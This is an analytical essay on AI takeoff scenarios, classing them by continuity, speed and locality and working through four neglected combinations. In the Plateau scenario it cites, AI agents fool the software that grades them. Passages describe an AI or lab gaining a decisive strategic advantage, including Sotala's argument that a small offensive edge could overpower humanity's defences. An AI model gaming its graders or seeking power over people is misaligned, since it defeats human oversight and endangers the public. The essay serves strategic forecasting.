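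Sullivan and Feldman define their scenarios with three yes-or-no questions. Does AI reach superintelligence, or does it remain "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others? Can rivals easily copy a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier? The second question is the closest to locality, though it concerns countries more than projects.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China |
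|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing |

World Three is one of the few published treatments of rapid progress that no single group can keep to itself. Breakthroughs come quickly, and rivals copy them through espionage, leaked models or distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). Sullivan and Feldman think the United States would then need to focus on withstanding attacks. A single national champion would add little security, since others would soon copy whatever it built. Many AI companies would fail because they couldn't profit from their discoveries for long.

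The advice on chip exports depends on why copying is easy. American controls would be almost useless if China had its own supply of good chips, but they could still delay China if it relied on stolen models or published algorithms. World Four begins with a brief American lead, which the US government could use to block others or to strengthen its own and its allies' defences.

Sullivan and Feldman also note that being first would matter more if progress kept compounding, because the leader's progress would start compounding earlier. This complicates the link between easy copying and a global takeoff. If capability doubled every month, a rival that took two months to copy each advance would be only a quarter as capable as the leader.

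The same problem affects CFG's definition of a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. A scenario that gives the lead time but not the pace of progress doesn't specify how local the takeoff is.

Takahashi's four scenarios differ mainly in whether any AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the singleton scenario, one does. In the multipolar scenario, treaties or other outside forces prevent any AI from gaining that advantage, although one might still gain it later. In the ecosystem scenario, there are many interdependent AIs, and none can dominate the others. In the upper-bound scenario, AI never reaches human level.

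Takahashi assumes that technology spreads and that imbalances of power usually even out. A singleton therefore has to make a temporary lead permanent before the others catch up. Even a large lead in computing power may not be enough, because many prediction problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra variable doubles the work, an AI with 64 times its rival's computing power can handle only six more variables. This gives good reason to doubt that a modest lead lets an AI outguess everyone. The argument applies less to weapons or factories, where 64 times the output could be decisive without better predictions.

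### Speed

Most of these sets vary whether AI gets far beyond human level, which isn't the same as varying how long it takes. Half of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds have no takeoff, and the other half have one of unstated length. Their essay describes breakthroughs that compound quickly in World Three and suggests that development could be more measured in World Two, where the United States has no serious competitor.

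CFG sorts its scenarios into "fast" and "gradual", but "gradual" means that progress levels off. In its Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them instead of mastering the tasks. In Big AI, a few companies sell very capable agents that still need human oversight. Neither scenario is a slow takeoff, because AI never does nearly all of the AI research. CFG cautions that its dimensions of speed and concentration "are not precisely defined".

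Of the five scenarios, only Takeoff clearly includes superintelligence in its numerical projections. The projections use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which CFG expects scores to level off below about 1.7. Scores stay below that level in CFG's other fast scenarios, but in Takeoff a superintelligent AI finds solutions that push them higher.

Pavel and colleagues don't vary speed either. They warn that a rapid arrival would leave governments little time to adapt, but only "The Wild Frontier" and "The AGI Coup" explicitly include AI beyond human level. Of those two, only "The AGI Coup" describes a period of rapid growth in capabilities. In "The Wild Frontier", the rapid change is mainly in AI's deployment.

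Takahashi explains why a takeoff might be slow but doesn't say how long one would last. Once an AI has exhausted improvements to its software, it must upgrade its hardware to improve further, and experiments on new physical effects take a certain amount of time however clever the experimenter is. Simulation may not help, because simulating unfamiliar physics in enough detail usually takes longer than the real process. An AI could become a singleton by extending a small lead through repeated hardware upgrades. If each upgrade took years, the takeoff would be slow and local, but Takahashi doesn't develop this scenario.

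Sarma and colleagues give the clearest published statement of a slow takeoff in RAND's 2026 review of forecasting. They describe a "persistent bottleneck" view in which a decade or more separates AI that can fully automate research and development from superintelligence. Hardware, data, missing theory or diminishing returns could cause the delay.

The review then groups opinions into typical positions, none of which includes this view that AI will automate its own research and then take more than ten years to get far beyond human level. "Scaling maximalists" expect AI-driven research to shorten takeoff. People who expect a new paradigm either think takeoff will be gradual or consider the question premature. "Economic skeptics" mainly expect slow adoption.

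### Continuity

None of the five sets varies continuity, though CFG's comes closest. CFG began with 25 factors, such as the state of the US–China rivalry and whether powerful models were openly available, and cut them to nine to keep the number of combinations manageable. It then used morphological analysis, which meant giving each factor two possible values, generating all 512 combinations, and discarding those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.

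CFG dropped 16 factors, including "discontinuous take-off". It wanted factors that were as causally independent as possible and neither too far up nor too far down the chain of causes. It considered discontinuous takeoff too far up, since the effect would mostly be to make misalignment more likely. That view of the effects seems too narrow, because a sudden takeoff would also affect whether anyone could catch up with the leader, and CFG kept the existence of a clear front-runner as a factor.

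Another problem is that CFG defines discontinuity by speed. It calls a takeoff discontinuous if a developer goes from automating half of AI research to having superintelligence in less than a month. Sixteen doublings of effective compute in a month would meet that definition even if each followed smoothly from the last, but a jump worth thirty years of progress followed by a decade of factory building would not. So even if CFG had kept this factor, its scenarios wouldn't have covered continuity separately from speed.

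RAND's review mixes the dimensions in a similar way. Its section on takeoff is about how quickly AI improves after reaching human level, but the "gradual" position holds that improvement will be continuous and observable. The "rapid" position holds that years of progress could take months or weeks, and one version adds that a single project outpaces the rest of the world. A continuous takeoff lasting eight months in one lab would fit parts of both. Sarma and colleagues recognise some of the difficulty, noting that *AI 2027* may be consistent with gradual takeoff and that the two positions may be less distinct in practice than they look.

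They also mention a 2025 RAND paper by Chessen and Chowdhury that classifies AGI futures by features including centralised ownership and takeoff speed. The features they mention correspond to locality and speed, but not continuity.

### The eight combinations

The table lists the 26 scenarios alongside the arguments from earlier sections. The middle column contains accounts that specify all three labels. The last column contains scenarios that leave at least one label open, so they could belong in several rows.

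| Combination | Accounts that settle all three labels | Scenarios that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpy-fast-local | Yudkowsky's classic scenario; Byrnes's brain-like AI | Singleton; The New '90s; World Two |
| Smooth-slow-global | AI as normal technology | Ecosystem; The Wild Frontier |
| Smooth-fast-local | *AI 2027* | Singleton; The New '90s; World Two |
| Smooth-fast-global | Hanson's emulation economy | Ecosystem; The Wild Frontier; World Three; one ending of Takeoff |
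| Smooth-slow-local | None | Singleton; The New '90s; World Two |
| Jumpy-fast-global | None | Ecosystem; The Wild Frontier; World Three; one ending of Takeoff |
| Jumpy-slow-local | None | Singleton; The New '90s; World Two |
| Jumpy-slow-global | None | Ecosystem; The Wild Frontier |

Four of the eight combinations have no fully specified account. Three of those four involve a jump, and three involve a slow takeoff.

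Some entries in the middle column are also doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor question whether superintelligence makes sense, so their scenario may have no takeoff. Hanson's scenario may begin with a sudden jump when the first emulation works. *AI 2027* is clearly smooth and fast, because AI research accelerates to superintelligence within about a year and the AI Futures Project says its model has no discontinuities. It is less clearly local, because a Chinese rival stays within months of the American company at the centre of the story.

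CFG added the Takeoff ending in the last column late, after Chinese companies released competitive open-weight models. It changed one ending so that AI development was spread more widely around the world. Takeoff is arguably also smooth, since automated research speeds up over several years. Counting it as smooth would give smooth-fast-global a second full account but wouldn't fill any empty rows.

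Forethought noted part of this gap in 2025, writing that scenarios with long delays and industrial expansion had received little strategic analysis. Later work has covered some of the economics. Binder estimated how quickly an automated economy could grow, and Davidson considered whether one country could outgrow the rest. On strategy, Sullivan and Feldman recommend investing in robotics and manufacturing in case China tries to profit from American breakthroughs without racing for the frontier. But none of these works describes how rival projects and governments would act during a takeoff that lasts more than ten years, so long delays remain much less studied than industrial expansion.

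### What surveys ask

Surveys could show whether experts consider the empty rows plausible, but they rarely cover more than one dimension. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports on 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected between April and June 2026, mostly from its members. Respondents estimated how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens, and 46% leaned toward concentration and 54% toward diffusion. Only 10% chose a score near the middle, so most respondents fell into two opposed camps, though they were modest about their ability to predict that far ahead.

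The share of respondents who chose concentration fell with age, from 61% among those aged 35 to 49 to 53% among those aged 50 to 64 and 32% among those aged 65 or over. The oldest group was also the largest, so giving the three groups equal weight would shrink the majority for diffusion to about 51%.

This survey covers locality but defines it differently from the combinations. Three equally capable developers would be at the most concentrated end of CFR's scale, even though none of them would outstrip the others. Brandt and Segal report no question about how long takeoff would last or whether progress would jump.

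An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did ask about speed. The median respondent put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of human-level machine intelligence and 75% within thirty. The 10% refers to a fast takeoff, but the other 65 percentage points could include fast, intermediate and slow ones, because the survey had no cut-off between two and thirty years.

The most widely cited recent survey of AI researchers is mainly useful for timelines. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median date is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates concern human-level work, so the 69-year gap between them is not a forecast of a very slow takeoff. It seems to come from the wording of the questions and the time needed to put machines into use.

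RAND's interviews are similarly limited. Pavel and colleagues asked which governance outcomes were likely or desirable, and what would happen if companies or the US government led development. None of their listed questions covers how long takeoff would last or whether it would involve jumps.

Even three good surveys, one on each dimension, wouldn't show how likely the combinations are. Suppose experts gave a 60% chance of a fast takeoff and a 46% chance of a local one. The chance of a takeoff that is both could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on how the two are correlated. With all three dimensions, and leaving aside intermediate cases, there are eight combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so it takes seven numbers to specify them, and three separate surveys provide only three.

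Surveys could cover combinations of speed and locality by asking conditional questions, such as how likely a local outcome is if takeoff lasts under three years and if it lasts over ten. CFR has asked similar questions about events. More than 60% of respondents thought that nationalising a frontier lab would concentrate capabilities, and more than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread them. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because officials need to know how their own choices would change the outcome.

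### Why some combinations get little attention

Vocabulary probably explains much of this. A writer choosing between "gradual" and "rapid" has no obvious place for a jump followed by ten years of construction. CFG's discontinuity factor measured speed, even though its researchers were trying to separate causes. Language models drafted most of RAND's 2026 review, partly from what they had learned in training, so its categories probably reflect how the existing literature groups these questions.

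A focus on the worst cases explains some of the other gaps. Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact, not their probability. CFG left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models are available without large-scale misuse. Its reason was that scenarios with misuse were more relevant to policy, not that the harmless version was unlikely. A slow takeoff gives governments more time, so it attracts less interest from people looking for emergencies. This explanation works poorly for jumpy-fast-global, because dangerous abilities suddenly appearing in dozens of countries at once would clearly be an emergency.

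The form of a scenario also limits what it can cover. *AI 2027* is meant to be as concrete and accurate as possible, so it has to follow one path. Its authors later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, so the story leaves out less likely years. Sets with several scenarios are also limited, but less so. CFG aimed for about ten to avoid overwhelming its readers.

Short horizons make slow takeoffs especially hard to include. CFG wrote its scenarios year by year from 2025, with projections extending to 2032. CFR asked about 2035. A takeoff that began in 2027 and lasted more than ten years would still be under way in both years, and a reader who saw only the first few years might mistake it for a plateau.

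Writers ignore some combinations partly because they are unlikely. Jumpy-slow-local, for example, needs both a jump that can't be exploited with existing chips and a lead that survives ten years of copying and theft, so it was unlikely to be anyone's main forecast.

But CFG removed discontinuity before it tested any combinations for plausibility, and the other sets never included it as a variable, so the record doesn't show that these projects considered combinations with discontinuity and rejected them. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

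Low odds for each combination can also add up. If the four empty rows had a 4% chance each, there would be a 16% chance that one of them happened, and many governments plan for threats they consider less likely than that. Planning for a neglected combination would be most worthwhile if that combination required different preparations from the familiar ones. For example, secure labs and a plan for one dominant project would help little if an algorithm worth twenty years of progress were already public.

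## Four neglected combinations worked through

Nobody has published a full account of these four combinations, so the stories below are invented, as are any numbers without a named source. Each story covers the same hypothetical takeoff of 16 doublings of effective compute.

Three of the stories start with a jump worth ten years of progress, which is hard to fit into a takeoff of 16 doublings. Effective compute grew about tenfold a year from 2020 to 2024, and ten years at that pace would be 33 doublings. So either takeoff spans far more than 16 doublings, or progress slows before the jump, for example because chip production stops growing. The stories assume that progress has slowed to one doubling a year, so a ten-year jump is ten doublings, or a roughly 1,000-fold gain, and leaves six doublings after it.

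The returns to research, $r$, largely determine how long those six take. The table assumes that the jump uses up easy ideas just as ten years of ordinary progress would, and that research depends only on the number of AI researchers.

| $r$ | First doubling after the jump | All six remaining doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 17 months |

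All three values are well within the range of published estimates, so the same jump could begin a fast takeoff or a slow one.

### Jumpy-fast-global

In 2031, AI does nearly all the research at fifteen projects in nine countries. A university group posts online a training method worth ten years of progress, and within six weeks all fifteen projects are running it on chips they already own. With an $r$ of 1.2, their AI systems are far beyond human level about a year and a half later.

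Publication is the simplest way for a breakthrough to reach everyone at once. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A commenter on the announcement objects that researchers will probably discover and publish the kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects, which would run on modest hardware. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. That is a good precedent for publishing a breakthrough, but the effect wasn't sudden, because developers needed years to get from the transformer to today's models. Another commenter replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, small groups couldn't do much with a new method, but the owners of a dozen large clusters could all adopt it.

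A leak would also spread a breakthrough, but the takeoff would start out local because only the lab that trained the model would have it before the leak.

Separate discoveries are less likely to bring everyone the same jump at once. Suppose ten labs search independently, each with a constant chance of success and an average wait of two years. On average, the first lab succeeds after two or three months, the second less than three months later, and the fifth 13 months after the first. For most of them to succeed within weeks of each other, they would need a common cause, such as a new chip or steadily improving models. Improving models may be why Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses at about the same time.

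A jump might even come from combining AI systems that already exist. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent divides up the work of writing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. They think such groups could become generally capable gradually, or very suddenly if someone introduced a better "orchestrator", the software that hands out the tasks. If the developer released the orchestrator openly, anyone who could rent the agents could use it.

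Arithmetic shows why the change could be sudden. Suppose a job needs 20 skills and each agent has a 60% chance of having any given skill. A single agent has all 20 only 0.004% of the time, but ten agents have all 20 between them 99.8% of the time. A good orchestrator could therefore turn near-certain failure into near-certain success without any improvement in the agents. Real groups would do less well, because many agents run on the same model and have the same gaps. A shared model would also make the takeoff less global than it looked, since the company that owned the model could withdraw it.

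Idle hardware would make any of these jumps bigger but, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains, it wouldn't cause one. Suppose AI research uses 1% of the world's AI chips because current systems aren't good enough to justify using more. If AI improves gradually and research doubles its share of the chips every year, it takes nearly seven years to absorb them all, without a jump. If a method that is 1,000 times better arrives instead, owners can switch all their chips to research within weeks. The total gain is then 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, nearly seven of which come from switching existing chips to research. The gain is global only if the chips belong to many different projects.

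A treaty could let both chips and algorithms accumulate. Under *AI 2040*'s Plan A, companies must publish their new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, while the world keeps building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes what happens if the treaty fails. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a software explosion about five times as fast. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year therefore takes about two weeks if the treaty fails in 2033, and less than a day if it fails in 2040.

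In the Forethought post, Davidson worries most about one project cheating in secret. But if the treaty collapsed openly, every project could start using the same banned algorithms on the same day, and their capabilities would all jump together without a new discovery.

That case also avoids the best objection to this combination, Christiano's argument that labs would normally have used slightly worse versions of the method first, turning one big jump into several small ones. A treaty would prevent labs from using those versions too.

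Even if projects jump at the same time, one may pull ahead afterwards. Suppose one of ten projects has 30% of the chips, the others share the rest equally, and all of them stop publishing after the jump. The largest project has almost four times as many chips as each rival. By the time it completes two more doublings, each of the others has completed about half of one, and it has outstripped them combined. So this combination quickly becomes local unless the projects keep sharing ideas or have similar numbers of chips.

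An early sign would be labs in several countries matching a major result at full strength within weeks, on chips they already had.

### Jumpy-slow-global

The same method comes out in 2031 and spreads just as quickly, but the next improvements depend on experience outside the lab. AI can now design drugs, factories and companies, but the designs have to be tested to see which ones work. Each doubling takes a two-year round of trials, so the last six doublings take twelve years. Firms in dozens of countries run the trials and sell one another the results.

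*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect such delays. It argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. This contact has to happen in sequence, so six two-year trials that each depend on the results of the last take twelve years, however many AIs there are. The need for broad experience also favours a global outcome, because no single lab runs enough hospitals and factories to collect it all.

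Construction could cause similar delays. If the new method worked best on a kind of chip that nobody made yet, everyone might have the design but would have to wait for factories. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), puts the time to get a chip factory running at 2.5 to 6.5 years. Two or three generations of factories could take a decade.

Adoption might be slow as well. Tomašev and colleagues note that companies adopting electricity or computers first had to spend heavily on reorganising, so their measured productivity fell before it rose. They expect AI agents to form only a sparse network if connecting them to existing businesses stays expensive. But if common technical standards bring that cost close to zero, they think "hyper-adoption" could follow, in which the network quickly becomes much more complex. A jumpy-slow-global takeoff that depended on slow adoption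 could therefore speed up with little warning.

The obvious objection is that AI that is suddenly 1,000 times more efficient should improve itself, since software research doesn't need hospitals or factories. It would do so if $r$ were 1.2. The slow version requires either an $r$ below 1 or too little for AI to learn inside a data centre. That lack of learning material is more plausible for some skills than for others. AI might soon be far better than people at mathematics and programming but still need years of practice at running a government department, and takeoff isn't over until AI is far ahead at nearly all cognitive work.

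Better learners would also need fewer rounds of trials. If AI could learn as much from three rounds as it used to learn from six, the twelve years would shrink to six years, which is no longer slow.

Progress could also come in several bursts. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* expects each new capability to improve rapidly while there are easy gains and then level off. Different projects would start with different strengths, so they probably wouldn't all end up with the same capabilities. The takeoff could still be global, with one country ahead in medicine and another in robotics.

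If this combination were under way, the best models would come from the developers with the most trials and customers, even when other labs had many more chips.

### Smooth-slow-local

In 2030, an American company with government backing controls 30% of the world's effective compute for frontier AI, and its total grows 12% more each year than everyone else's. No one makes a breakthrough in this scenario. The company buys struggling rivals, wins defence contracts and gets the first delivery of every new chip. After seven and a half years, it has as much compute as everyone else combined. After fifteen, when its AI is far beyond human level, it has 70%.

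Kokotajlo's review of the soft-takeoff argument lists several ways a leader can keep pulling ahead. The best-known project attracts talent and investment more easily, more users may bring it more data, and big companies often lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to compete. An advantage of 12% a year doesn't need anything more dramatic than these effects, but it has to last.

The most detailed argument for this combination is Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It starts from an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Growth may then keep accelerating, and the larger economy may accelerate sooner. The table applies Davidson's growth equation to two economies that don't trade. They start with 60% and 40% of world output, and initially grow by 6% and 4% a year.

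| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

For the first ten years, the leader's share rises by less than one percentage point a year, which might not alarm anyone. Most of the change comes near the end.

Davidson then considers what could stop this. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. The United States has about a quarter, but a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take it to roughly 70%, and together with its allies it already has more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade suddenly might reduce output everywhere to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still be ahead, and it could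 avoid most of the damage by cutting its ties gradually.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can take robots apart and train their own AI on the answers of any model they can use. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by telling, say, German workers how to build robots in German factories. The next generation of robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

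Current American policy is only partly suited to that. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left some countries far behind, and says the administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance. But the administration wants to achieve this partly by exporting technology, which could make other countries dependent on American suppliers but would also help them keep up.

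A dominant country with several competing AI companies wouldn't make the takeoff local. Davidson thinks it is conceivable but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose the company has a monopoly on frontier AI and owns $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of physical capital. Nine doublings would put the company ahead. In Davidson's example, it has nine months before rivals catch up in AI, so its capital would have to double every month.

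In the slow version, the company's capital doubles less quickly, so its monopoly has to last longer. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that pace, the monopoly would have to last almost nine years even if nobody else built anything, and about 17 years if everyone else's capital doubled every two years. A government is unlikely to leave such a company alone for that long unless it is the company's partner or has come under the company's control.

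Sytsma's simulations also suggest that slow dominance is possible but fragile. The model has two blocs, one of which starts with an advantage that lasts 3 to 24 months. A lead in AI helps a bloc use AI more widely, which brings in experience and income, and the income pays for more hardware. In 2,024 of 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Only 82 of those runs (4%) got there without AI progress speeding up further AI progress.

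That 4% slightly understates the case for slow dominance, because the input ranges gave most runs self-reinforcing progress. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have lacked self-reinforcing progress, so roughly one in twenty of those reached the 100-fold gap, compared with almost four in five of the others. None of these figures is a probability, because Sytsma chose very wide ranges for inputs that nobody has measured.

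The slow cases were much easier to stop. Sytsma tested a package of chip controls and other hardware limits that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6% of the cases with it. This is the best objection to smooth-slow-local, because everyone can see the leader pulling ahead and has ten years to respond.

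However, the leader may not need to surpass everyone else to dominate them. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a fast takeoff is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive strategic advantage. An AI needs an offensive ability that beats humanity's defences, and a small edge in one field, such as biological warfare, might be enough because defenders have to stop every attack.

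Sotala adds that an AI must be able to rebuild after a destructive attack. If it relies on power stations that people run, killing those people would also cut off its electricity. In a slow takeoff, this protection would weaken each year as machines took over more of the economy.

Sotala's argument implies that a decisive advantage is easier to get, but not that takeoff will be more local. If a small edge in one field is enough, even the third-best project might have one. A slow takeoff also gives defenders years to stockpile vaccines and secure their computers. So the argument is a better reason to worry about slow takeoffs in general than to expect a single winner.

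If the leading project's share of the world's frontier computing power rises for several years in a row, the takeoff may be becoming local, even if rivals' models are never more than a few months behind.

### Jumpy-slow-local

In 2031, a government laboratory discovers a training method worth ten years of progress and tells nobody. It owns 5% of the world's AI chips. It has used up the easy ideas, so each doubling now takes two years and the remaining six take twelve. Other projects still have easy ideas left and complete one doubling a year.

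The laboratory's lead shrinks even if the secret is safe. The laboratory starts ten doublings of efficiency ahead and loses half a doubling a year. With 5% of the chips, it must be more than 19 times as efficient as its rivals to outstrip them combined, which it manages for eleven and a half years. With 1% of the chips, it would have to be more than 99 times as efficient, and its lead would fall below that in less than seven years.

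If the method leaks, the other projects make the same jump, and together they immediately overtake the laboratory because they own 95% of the chips. The laboratory therefore has to keep the method secret for almost the whole twelve years. The table shows the chance that it succeeds for different half-lives, where a half-life is the time in which a secret has a 50% chance of leaking.

| Half-life | Comparable case | Chance of lasting twelve years |
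|---|---|---|
| 5 months | OpenAI's first reasoning model | About 1 in 470 million |
| 4 years | The American nuclear monopoly | 12.5% |
| 12 years | None | 50% |
| 37 years | None | 80% |

One case is a crude basis for estimating a half-life, but the secret would clearly have to last far longer than recent AI secrets have. Ideas can also spread gradually. Sytsma's central assumption is that a technological gap shrinks by about 15% a year as followers catch up. At that rate, a lead of ten doublings would fall below the required level in under six years, even if the laboratory improved as fast as everyone else.

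Secrets might last longer once AI does all the research. A commenter on Forethought's essay about outgrowing the world argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply, because no human would know the important details and no human spy could join a company of AI systems. This is plausible for the details of a method, but the laboratory would also have to hide what the method can do, because rivals can find a method more easily once they know it is possible. Davidson thinks OpenAI made reasoning models much easier to reproduce when it announced its first one with a graph of how performance rose with computing power.

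The conditions that make this takeoff slow also make it hard to hide. If AI 1,000 times better than anyone else's still needs twelve years, progress is probably limited by something physical, such as the need for new factories or large experiments. Those need suppliers, electricity and construction workers, and satellites can photograph them. This is a stronger objection than the risk of a leak, because better security wouldn't remove it.

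A treaty is the most believable setting for this combination, because it would hold everyone else back. Alexander (2026) writes in *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a passage that puts the share China could divert without giving the United States clear proof at 0.1% to 1.4%. The AI Futures Project expects secret projects to get the algorithms anyway, so it relies on keeping chips away from them.

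With rivals held at an agreed ceiling, a secret project that made a ten-year jump could stay ahead with even 1% of the chips. But it would have to stay hidden, because the other projects would have nearly all the chips and a library of banned algorithms. If they discovered it and abandoned the treaty, the takeoff would become global and fast within weeks. Inspectors should therefore look for organisations that buy much more electricity and hardware than their known products could use.

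### Takeoffs that change type midway

Several of these takeoffs fit their labels only part of the time. In the smooth-slow-local story, the American company doesn't pull ahead of everyone else until halfway through, so the takeoff is smooth-slow-global before then. Any takeoff that is both jumpy and slow has at least one long smooth stretch, because a jump is over almost at once.

Whether progress is jumpy or local can change from one month to the next, but speed describes the length of the whole takeoff. We can apply it to a single phase by asking how long the takeoff would last at that phase's pace throughout. A takeoff of 16 doublings would be fast if each doubling took less than about two months and slow if each took more than seven and a half months.

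Suppose one lab completes twelve doublings in a year and then runs into a limit, and many projects together complete the remaining four over the next eleven years. The takeoff lasts twelve years, so it counts as slow, and it is global for most of that time. But three-quarters of the progress happens in the first year, inside one lab. A government that had prepared for a "smooth-slow-global" takeoff would have the wrong plan for that year, when the lab could seize power.

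Forethought's bumpy scenario has this shape, and the physical economy could produce it too. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* predicts that the intelligence explosion will be followed by a slower acceleration in physical production. At first, AI directs human workers. Robots then build and run factories without people, and eventually machines may assemble things atom by atom. A fast software phase could therefore give one company superhuman AI at the start of a much slower industrial phase. Davidson later added a note to the essay on outgrowing the world, saying that the company in its example should have just been through a software explosion. That makes it more plausible that the company's factories and robots could multiply quickly enough.

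Political decisions can also change the type of takeoff. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In Alexander's account of Plan A, the race of the late 2020s ends with a deal between the United States and China. The two countries jointly raise the ceiling on AI capabilities, make the resulting systems available to everyone, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches the best human experts. An intelligence explosion follows in about 2040, after people have handed some powers of government, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI systems they trust.

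Takeoff, as defined here, has begun by the time of the pause and ends soon after 2040, so it lasts five years or more. That places it between fast and slow, but this label describes neither the pause nor the explosion that follows it well. During the pause, capabilities barely improve and many countries share them. The explosion could be very fast, depending on how carefully the AI systems proceed with a huge stock of chips. Meanwhile, the economy grows quickly. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes output roughly doubling every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

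The pause lasts only as long as both countries want it to. Under Plan A, each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them as punishment for cheating. Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the punishment. If China punished American cheating this way, it would lose its own data centres too, along with the new factories and robots that could quickly replace them. A leader who hesitated for a few days might also act too late.

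Davidson leans instead towards stopping the growth of computing power while letting software improve slowly. With fewer chips in the world, an explosion after a failed treaty would be much less sudden. However, software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, so this version of the pause might guard better against a fast phase but worse against a secret project.

Alexander says that the explosion in the story starts in 2040 mainly to keep the narrative moving, and that if the AI systems starting it needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should let them wait. The takeoff would then last more than sixty years and count as slow, though the explosion at the end might be just as fast.
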